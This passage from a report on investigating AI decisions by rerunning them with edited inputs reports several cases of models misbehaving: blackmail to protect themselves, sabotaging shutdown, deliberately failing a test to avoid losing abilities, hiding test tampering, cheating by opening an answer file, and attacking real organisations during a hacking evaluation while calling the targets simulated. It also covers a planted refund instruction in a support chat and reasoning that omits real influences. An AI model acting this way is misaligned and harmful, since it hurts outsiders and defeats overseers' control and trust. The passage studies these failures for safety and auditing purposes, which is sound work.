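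Every group's names must appear equally often on strong and weak applications, including in any subset that the auditor analyses separately. Vohra and Ravikiran also recommend planting a disparity as small as the smallest gap that would matter. If a regulator cares about gaps of 2 percentage points, the auditor can copy the data and change 2 in every 100 of one group's answers from yes to no. If the analysis misses that change, it could miss a real gap of the same size.

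## Investigations of AI agents that misbehaved

An agent is harder to rerun than a hiring model that reads one file and gives one answer. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and the result of each one becomes part of the prompt for the next. If an investigator changes the third step, the fourth starts from a different prompt, and the recorded steps after that no longer apply. The agent may also have deleted a file, sent an email or spent money, and restoring its prompt doesn't undo those actions.

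*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which is about what long-running agents should keep in their prompts, gives two reasons for not rerunning a whole task: it is expensive, and later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Its system keeps everything before one decision fixed, edits the text given to the model at that point, and compares the decisions with and without the edit. This is similar to the hiring test, which also has one prompt and one answer. It can show what influenced a decision, but not whether that decision affected the outcome fifty steps later.

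### Finding the step that mattered

Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, looks for the step that determined the outcome. In his example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund caused the harm, but the agent had decided to do so one step earlier.

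For each step, the software keeps the earlier steps as recorded, has the same model redo that step from the same prompt, and lets the run continue to the end. It does this many times and counts how often the outcome is still bad. These are unchanged reruns that start partway through. The software can also force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier conversation or swap in another model.

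Suppose a fresh refund decision would be wrong 40% of the time. Redoing that step then cuts the rate of bad outcomes from 100% to 40%. Redoing the order lookup has the same effect, because the agent then also makes the refund decision again. Redoing the payment or the confirmation doesn't change the rate. Shah's rule is to pick the last step where a fresh choice changes the outcome, which here is the decision to give the refund. A step counts as changing the outcome if the 95% interval for its effect excludes zero.

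The answer can depend on how many runs the investigator does. If redoing the payment step prevented the refund 2% of the time, 20 runs would probably include no such case, and the rule would still identify the decision as the cause. About ten of 500 runs would prevent the refund, so the rule would identify the payment instead.

The last-step rule can also hide a shared cause. In Shah's artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong, Shapley values split the blame almost evenly. His figures imply that each of these steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the software redoes it. Redoing the earlier step also redoes the later one, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 9%. Redoing only the later step lowers it to 30%. The rule would name only the later step, although getting either one right would have prevented the failure.

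Both of Shah's tests used artificial runs in which he had planted the cause. His demonstrations used simulated tools that always return the same results, and he did not cover real tools with side effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) add in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that he did not report how closely his replays matched the original runs.

### Checking that the restored run is the same run

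Pakhomov and Nijkamp show why this matching needs to be measured. They saved 24 states of AgentCE-Bench, a test environment for agents in which tools can fail at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed program so that any difference had to come from the environment. For all 24 states, five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

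The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, every replay matched. An investigator who compared replays only with one another would have missed the fault, as would one who checked only the program's final grade, which never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would alter what a language model does.

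*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies agents that handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. Before changing anything, the software repeats every recorded action and confirms that every result is identical to the original. Thirteen models examined 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and each proposed one replacement action per run. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from the action it had originally taken, which served as a placebo.

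Without the placebo, a diagnosis would get credit whenever the agent happened to do better on a second try. These agents rarely did, because the researchers had kept only failures that the agent almost never recovered from. Diagnoses from Grok 4.7, the best-performing model, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points more than the placebo did, though the differences between models could all be due to chance. In five of the runs, no model could rescue the agent.

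Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an action can rescue a run by making up for an earlier mistake, without correcting the mistake that first sent the run wrong. Their score therefore measures where someone could still have saved the run, which is close to what Shah's rule is meant to find. This may be more useful to an engineer than to someone assigning blame.

### Reasoning that comes back after deletion

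Many agents write out their reasoning between actions, and an investigator can delete a sentence of it to see whether the sentence mattered. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that this test can mislead, because the model often writes the same idea again later.

Researchers tested four reasoning models in a scenario where a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair, apparently to protect itself. For each model, they collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail, then restarted the reasoning 100 times from each sentence. When they compared the results with and without a sentence in its original place, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. They then removed an idea each time it returned until it was gone, counted the removals, and measured how its complete absence affected the outcome.

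Plans, such as a sentence proposing an email that threatens exposure, now had larger effects than other sentences. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", stopped reappearing after one to four removals and had almost no effect on the decisions. If two outcomes were equally likely, an effect of this size would shift their probabilities by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Macar and colleagues suggest that the models wrote these statements more to justify a decision than to reach it. An unwritten tendency towards self-preservation could still have influenced the decisions, since deleting sentences tests only what the model wrote.

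The researchers also inserted sentences meant to discourage the blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an alternative. The sentences they wrote by hand had little effect on the outcome. These fitted the surrounding text badly, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences the model had produced at the same point in the reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail altogether. When an edit has no effect, the factor may not have mattered, or the edit may have been unconvincing.

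### Why Kimi K2.5 warned the investors

In 2026, researchers at MATS, a training programme, applied counterfactual replay to several kinds of alarming behaviour. Aditya and Gerson call this work model forensics. They argue that if a coding agent puts a bug into the software that monitors it, the developer needs to know whether the agent was scheming or confused, because the two problems need different remedies.

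In the researchers' most detailed case, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company. One of the company's files showed that its main client, a security agency in Myanmar, was using the product to track members of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed this or otherwise raised concerns in the email. When the researchers replaced the file's contents with something harmless, the model never raised concerns.

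The researchers then removed possible motives one at a time. Removing the ethical content by having the company track vehicles instead of people lowered the rate to 35%. Deleting a sentence that described the work as an automated process with little human checking lowered it to 51%. Stating that the investors faced no risk lowered it to 54%, and adding an assessment that the operations were lawful lowered it to 56%. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several motives together.

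Ethical concern was the largest influence Aditya and Gerson found, but the recipient also mattered. With the file unchanged, the model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. They conclude that the model was mainly warning people who were about to make a financial decision. An objection to the surveillance would not by itself explain why the model disclosed it to a regulator much less often than to an investor.

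Some influences seemed to appear only after the researchers removed stronger ones. In the original scenario, changing the company's country from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate at which the model spoke up by 6 points, which could be chance. After the researchers removed several other motives, the same change lowered the rate from 18% to 13%. When they also removed a hint that the company was misleading investors, it lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The country may have made no difference while the model had other sufficient reasons to speak up.

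The evidence for this last pattern is weaker than for the main result. The researchers counted 70 disclosures to investors, so the rate of 65% seems to come from just over 100 runs. The drops of 5 and 16 points differ by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 13 if the other conditions had about as many runs. The direction of the difference fits the explanation, but confirming it would take more runs.

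In another case, the changed input was who had tampered with a test. DeepSeek R1 found a note explaining that someone had deliberately made a maths test too easy, to keep the results from being used to deploy models in autonomous weapons. R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the note came from an earlier copy of itself, and in 7.4% when it came from a whistleblowing employee. Other models showed a much smaller difference. R1's reasoning often included the argument that it should act consistently with its earlier self. It expressed doubts about the note roughly equally often in both versions, so greater trust in its own word does not seem to explain the gap.

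In a third experiment, R1's behavior looked like self-preservation. R1 read that scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would lead its developers to erase some of its abilities, and it deliberately failed the test in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to fail. When Aditya and Gerson edited the files to make clear that the user did not, the rate fell to 4.2%. The same edits lowered the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero.

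### Resistance to being shut down

A similar dispute had arisen in 2025 over a test by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In the test, a model works through maths problems until a message warns that asking for the next one will shut down its machine. Palisade found that several models, o3 in particular, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, even when told to allow it. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued in response that the models were trying to finish the maths.

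They ran a close copy of the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Maths problems, then a shutdown warning | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
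| Shutdown requested only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The first figure, 93%, is the rate of all non-compliance rather than of sabotage alone. The researchers counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem, including attempts by the model to save its answers, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. When the model failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning always mentioned the need to complete its task or save its progress. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each.

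Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that conflicting instructions caused the resistance, and that the test provides little evidence of a drive to survive. They did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. Even after a thousand compliant runs in a row, the true rate of resistance could still be about 0.3%.

In a follow-up study that Palisade published at about the same time, clearer instructions did not completely remove the resistance. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own copy of the test and confirmed that it was less effective at preventing resistance. The team took this as further evidence that small differences in wording drive the behaviour. A more worrying interpretation is also possible, because the models sometimes resisted even though the instructions told them not to.

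A commenter on the Google DeepMind study argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish its work afterwards. On this view, the models may have followed this reasoning in every version of the test and complied only when an explicit instruction outweighed it. The commenter added that developers could not count on writing such an instruction for every harmful shortcut a capable agent might find. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about a single task differs from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the test gives no evidence of the latter. The commenter answered that the concern had never required a separate tendency.

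The edits cannot settle this disagreement. Telling the model that shutdown takes priority removes an ambiguity, but it also adds a stronger command. Placing the shutdown at the end of the task adds no command, and full compliance in that version is evidence against a strong wish to keep running for its own sake. However, both sides would expect a model to comply once it has nothing left to finish.

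### Attacks on real systems

The stakes were higher in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Its Claude models were doing hacking exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

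Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described this as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the test. By its account, the models attacked real targets mainly because they believed, arguably with good reason, that everything they could reach was simulated. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real.

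In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that withdrew much of this explanation. Its researchers had picked points in the transcripts, edited the model's input and let the same model continue from there. They could not let it attack the same organisations again, so in reruns of several steps another Claude model simulated the tools' results. A language model then judged whether each rerun contained the harmful action.

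| Model and starting point | Edit | Result of the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing a malicious software package | None | Acted outside its test environment in about 45% |
| | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never tried to upload the package by the original route |
| Internal research model, at the point where it had stopped attacking | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
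| | Company made to look fictitious | Stopped in none |
| | Its reasoning made to begin by stating that the company was real | Stopped in all |
| Claude Opus 4.7, facing a real company's website | None | Acted against the site in 69% |
| | Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| | Banner forbidding access | 23% |
| | Note from the operator forbidding access | None |

The result for Mythos 5 is the hardest to reconcile with the July explanation. In the original run, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout the run that its surroundings were simulated.

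If that belief had caused the attack, signs of a real internet should have made the attack less likely. The researchers added details such as genuine security certificates, and the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model had evidently registered the added details, so the objection that edits may be unconvincing carries less weight here. Yet it acted outside its test environment about as often as before. At an earlier point, when it was still exploring, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of reruns, regardless of the evidence.

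Only the unambiguous statement stopped the upload, and even then, in 22% of reruns, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package. The model's view of its surroundings did affect its behavior, but a real chance of harming outsiders was not enough to deter it. Other instances of Mythos 5, shown the incident's tool results one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. The model had clearly treated only about 1% that way during the incident. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue.

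The internal research model had stopped after recognising a real company's name, which in July looked like good judgment by the newest model. But when researchers restarted it from that point with nothing changed, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original stop may have been luck. Anthropic notes that even a low rate could make an eventual stop likely if the model made each decision independently. At 5.5% for every ten actions, the chance of stopping within a hundred would be about 43%. If the decisions are closely linked, however, the model might have gone on indefinitely.

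Opus 4.7 had already recognized that it was attacking a real company, so a record proving the company's age made no difference. The banner and the operator's note did make a difference, which suggests that the model had assumed it had permission. In reruns of key moments, its reasoning included questions about who owned the site or whether it was allowed to be there only 1.5% of the time.

The effect of an edit depended on its position as well as its content. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent actions build momentum that an earlier instruction cannot always overcome. An investigator who tested the reminder in only one position could therefore conclude that it nearly always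 works or that it usually fails.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could do harm. The configuration error was still the immediate cause, but it exposed these two failures. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said about them.

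The transcripts used in these reruns already contained many harmful actions by the model, which may have made it more likely to continue, and the invented tool results may not have resembled real ones. The rates also depend on what the researchers count. When they sampled only the next turn from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it went ahead about 77% of the time. When they counted whether it acted outside its test environment within five turns, the rate was about 45%. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

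Overall, though, the company trusts reruns less than a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is an odd preference after an episode in which the written reasoning misled the company.

Replaying one incident also reveals little about others. When the researchers gave the transcripts to different models, Claude Opus 5 always declined to go ahead at the decisive point in the Mythos 5 incident, but it almost always went ahead at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours on the network.

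### When an edit changes more than one thing

An edit can have unintended effects. In the Anthropic experiments, making the research model's reasoning begin with a statement that the company was real raised the rate of stopping from 5.5% to 100%. But beginning it with a neutral statement also raised the rate, to 14%. Some of that increase may be chance, but some may come from interrupting the model's reasoning, so the effect of the statement about the company is better measured against the 14% than the 5.5%.

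Google DeepMind's clearest instructions changed two things. They gave shutdown priority, and they told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Some of the improvement in the measured rate may therefore have come from explaining how to comply.

Aditya and Gerson consider edits to the prompt their most effective tool, but they warn that the first attempt rarely works as intended. In the arithmetic test, they first added a sentence saying that the goal was to measure the model's maximum ability, but R1 still failed deliberately in 34.9% of runs. Someone who stopped there might have blamed self-preservation for the remaining failures. The model's reasoning showed that it had read the sentence but given more weight to the file about the consequences of a high score. The more thorough edits removed nearly all the deliberate failures.

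The researchers advise reading the model's reasoning after every edit and testing the same factor with several different edits, since these are unlikely to share the same side effect. Another of their tests showed such a side effect. Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number using unreliable hints, and in 76.8% of runs it cheated by opening the file that contained the answer. To see whether the pressure of a formal evaluation was responsible, the researchers presented the task as a casual guessing game, and the rate fell to 56.5%. But the model also became more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which gave it a new reason to look for the file. The drop of about 20 points reflects both changes, so removing the pressure alone would probably have lowered the rate further.

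## Stated reasons compared with measured causes

Measuring what influenced a decision can take hundreds of runs, while asking the model for its reasons takes only one request. The bank's model might reply that it refused the loan because of the missed credit-card payment. If that explanation is correct, removing the missed payment from the file should lower the refusal rate, and closing the 14-month gap should make little difference. Replay measures the refusal rate after each change, so it can test a stated reason or any other explanation of a decision.

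Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score. They gave 18 models short cases, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and recorded each model's answer and explanation. Other models then predicted how the first model would answer a similar case that differed in at most two features. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

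(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation would have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

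However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men again. Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer per case, so chance variation may account for some of the wrong predictions.

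### The hint experiment

A narrower test plants one influence and checks whether the model reports it. Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reports what actually influenced the answer. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, uses a version of the test with four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and keep the question if the answer is correct.
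2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those cases have reasoning that acknowledges the hint's influence.

If 100 of 1,000 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 25 of them, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes the 900 answers that did not switch because they show no influence for the model to report. Chance can still distort the result. On a question with four options, a model that switches from the correct answer to another at random will choose the hinted one a third of the time. *CRoS* therefore uses questions without listed options.

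Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biases in prompts could change models' answers without appearing in their stated reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young extended their test to 12 models with public weights and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates also depend on how researchers classify the reasoning. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

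Models' final answers often leave out things that appear in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested whether words related to a hint appeared in the reasoning or the final answer. Among 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, 55.4% had such words only in the reasoning and 11.8% had them in neither place. Someone who saw only the final answers would therefore have found no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. Counting words probably overstates how open the models were, since reasoning can mention a hint without admitting that it mattered.

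### Current rates

In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested eleven leading commercial models on 1,708 trivia and common-misconception questions, each with a user's suggested answer. The models had to end each response with a line naming any supplied information their answer depended on, or "none".

To find out whether a suggestion had mattered, the researchers asked each question four more times without it. If the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it in at most one of the four reruns, they counted the suggestion as influential. If the model gave that answer in at least three reruns, or had not followed the suggestion in the first place, they counted it as non-influential. They left out cases where the model had followed the suggestion and gave the same answer in exactly two reruns.

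| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it was not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of non-influential suggestions that it does not credit. A model scores 0.50 if it always credits the suggestion, never credits it, or guesses at random. GPT-5.5 scored 0.66, the highest of the eleven models.

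At these rates, a model's failure to credit a suggestion is almost no evidence that the suggestion had no effect. Suppose a suggestion changes one answer in ten. Out of 100 answers from Claude Opus 5.5, about 97 would not credit the suggestion, and it would have changed 9 of those. When the model does not credit the suggestion, the chance that it changed the answer therefore falls only from 10% to about 9%. When GPT-5.5 does credit the suggestion, the chance rises to only about 21%, because GPT-5.5 so often credits suggestions that made no difference.

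Where a model gets information also affects whether its reasoning mentions using it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models clues to a user's views, such as their politics, placing the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer matched the user's views, every model's reasoning was less likely to include an explicit decision to tailor the answer if the clue had come through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

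The size of these differences is uncertain. Only 43% to 58% of the answers took the user's side, so some of those might have been the same without the clue, in which case there was no influence to report. But the result is a warning for anyone investigating agents, which get much of their information through tools.

Models can also fail to report influences that nobody planted. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used software to suggest factors that might affect hiring, loan and university admission decisions, then tested them on seven models. They found that some factors changed decisions even though the models' reasoning did not cite them as grounds. These included gender and race, and less expected factors such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing.

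### An omission is not always a false reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A short text cannot list everything that went into a model's calculation. When they let the models generate more text, acknowledgment of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint the model never mentions can still change its written reasoning, and through that its answer.

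Suppose the employer's model rejects Jamal Jones and gives thin experience as its reason. That judgment may have led to the rejection, but the model might have described the same experience as solid under the name Brendan Miller. The stated reason would then be genuine but would leave out the effect of the name, which only a comparison with the name changed can reveal.

### Searching for causes that nobody planted

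In a hint experiment, the researchers know the likely cause in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behaviour and then works out what caused it. It has four steps:

1. A target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses, flags surprising behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
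3. An investigating agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects a fresh set of responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One investigation costs about $1 to $2, excluding the cost of running the target model. In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program. The function `randomNum(max, min)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when its inputs are 10 and 2, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, and with the names `upper` and `lower`, it appeared in about 57%. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference. The names evidently caused the model to treat the first input as an upper limit.

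CHIVE also found stated reasons that were wrong. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the show was last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Random choice would pick it about as often, so the show's popularity seems to have contributed little. Shoppers made a similar mistake about the position of stockings, but nobody could rerun their choices.

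### Tools that read a model's internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test other ways of explaining a model. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer was yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15. With 30 responses per version, the margin of error can reach about 25 points, so a few labels could still be wrong. To reduce this risk, the researchers repeated the edits and dropped the roughly 10% of claims they could not reproduce.

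In some trials, Opus could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features.

None of the tools improved the predictions. The researchers measured how often a true claim received a higher probability than a false one, where guessing would score 0.5. When predicting Gemma 3 27B, Opus scored 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The overall result was the same for a second target model and two other predictors. One predictor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural-language autoencoder.

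The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely showed that one had caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the connection for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Its descriptions could also be misleading. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, which led Opus to predict, wrongly, that changing the default would have no effect.

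Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which uses such tools in its safety reports, and Karvonen and colleagues give reasons for not dismissing them:

- CHIVE tests only causes that someone can check by editing the prompt, while investigators need the tools most when no clean edit exists. An example is whether a model silently suspected that it was under test.
- Most of the behaviours in the study were simple, such as coding mistakes. A more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave clearer traces in the activations.
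- Detecting a concept such as concealment can be useful even if it did not cause the behaviour.
- Investigators often concentrate on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may carry more information than the average reading in the study.

The researchers also acknowledge that claims about a model's beliefs often imply causes. For example, learning that a model believed it was legitimate to bypass a security rule is reassuring only if the model would have obeyed the rule without that belief. The researchers therefore treat causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. Reruns with edited inputs later undercut one such claim about beliefs in Anthropic's first account of its hacking incidents.

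### Training models to report what influenced them

Researchers can also use replay results to train models to give better reasons. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved greatly and roughly matched Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. However, a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well, so the training had apparently taught the models how the target model tends to behave, without giving them any special insight into their own workings.

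Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Before training, the models' explanations had not helped at all, unlike those in Mayne and colleagues' study. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Mayne's models made yes-or-no decisions from a short list of features, while CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

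Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on their own responses, changing only the last line so that it correctly reported whether the supplied information had mattered. On a test set of 105 questions, the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B's last line rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74 but the last line stayed at 0.50.

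A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it does almost as well overall. It scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models seldom give a suggested wrong answer on their own. But the rule does not distinguish answers caused by the suggestion from matching answers the model would have given anyway. On cases where the model agrees with the user, the rule scored 0.50, while the three main trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.82.

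The improvement also carried over only partly to other sources of information. When the researchers put a wrong answer in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model, the trained Qwen3-8B gave the right answer only 1% of the time. Yet it cited the note as a reason in just 2% of the cases where the note influenced its answer. This is a serious gap for someone like Jones, because an employer's instructions would normally be in the system prompt.

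### Why rerunning is not always enough

Zhou and colleagues still treat rerunning as the reference standard. A single rerun without the suggestion recovered their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. This figure is inflated because that rerun was one of the four used to create the labels, and because they left out cases where the reruns split evenly, which are the hardest to judge from one run.

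They give three reasons for wanting models to report influences anyway. First, measuring influences takes at least one extra run per factor for every answer. With two pieces of information, their procedure takes eight extra runs, and factors that matter only in combination need more. Second, some inputs are hard to remove without changing the task, such as a system prompt, the earlier conversation or a tool result partway through an agent's work. Third, a user who receives a single answer may have no way to rerun the model.

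The computation that reruns require is a strong objection for a chatbot that answers millions of questions, but a much weaker one for a single disputed loan. The applicant lacks access to the model, but the bank or a regulator could rerun her file for her. A more basic difficulty is that some inputs cannot be removed cleanly. Training a model to state its reasons does not solve this, because the training labels also come from removing inputs. Zhou and colleagues advise that in high-stakes settings, a model's stated reasons should complement reruns, not replace them.

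### Tracing an influence inside the model

Replay can also guide a search inside the model. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), Im, Oldfield and colleagues asked two small models whether the writers of online posts had behaved badly. In half of the prompts, the user added that they thought the writer was in the wrong. The added opinion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma 4 E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

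The researchers checked 500 responses from each model to prompts that included the suggestion. At least 4 of Gemma's responses and at least 113 of DeepSeek's explicitly acknowledged the suggestion. These figures are not directly comparable to the acknowledgment rates in the hint experiment, because the suggestion left many of the answers unchanged.

To avoid comparing two different texts, Im and colleagues had the model process the same finished response with and without the suggestion, and compared the next-token probabilities at every point. They then trained a small add-on to reproduce the difference by changing the model's activations, which showed them where to look for the suggestion's effect. Much of the effect appeared at the tokens of the question and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation in the response, rather than at words that express the argument.

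The researchers tested this on the original models by copying activations at these places from one version of the run into the other. This closed 16% of the gap between the two sets of probabilities for Gemma and 19% for DeepSeek, several times as much as copying at randomly chosen places. Most of the gap remained, so they had located only part of the influence.

The suggestion also affected wording. One post was about a passenger who had complained about a flight delay. Simulating the removal of the suggestion at a single indentation made the model more likely to write that the passenger felt "unfairly" treated instead of "dismissed". A reader would have no reason to connect that word choice with the user's opinion.

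Im and colleagues present their work as evidence that activations can add to what written reasoning reveals. This doesn't contradict the CHIVE result, because Im and colleagues already knew which input had changed and could alter the activations, while the tools in the CHIVE test could only read them. Their method can show where a known influence acts, but an investigator has to find the influence first.

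### When a stated reason can stand in for a replay

A stated reason can replace a replay if someone has compared that model's statements with replays for the same kind of decision and input, and the error rate is acceptable. The comparison has to be that specific. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on users' suggestions, its balanced accuracy for information from tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Even with the full training, the model was wrong in about one in six scored responses. That error rate may be acceptable for a user who wants to know whether a chatbot is just repeating their opinion, but not for deciding whether a bank treated an applicant lawfully.

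Without such a comparison, a stated reason is most useful for choosing what to test. If the stated reason from the bank's model is the missed payment, the investigator should remove that from the input first. If the stated reason doesn't include the gap, the investigator should still test it, because current models' final answers leave out most of the influences that researchers have checked. Where an input cannot be removed cleanly, a stated reason may be the best evidence available, but it remains unconfirmed.

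## Systems that behave differently when they are tested

A replay explains a past decision only if the rerun system behaves as the original did, which a complete record does not guarantee. The model may detect that it is being tested and respond differently, or its owner may give the auditor a different system from the one in use. Applicants may also change their files once they learn what the model responds to, so that results from old cases no longer apply to new ones.

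### Noticing a test

Test recognition, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated. Recognition distorts an audit only if it changes the model's behaviour, so researchers measure the two separately.

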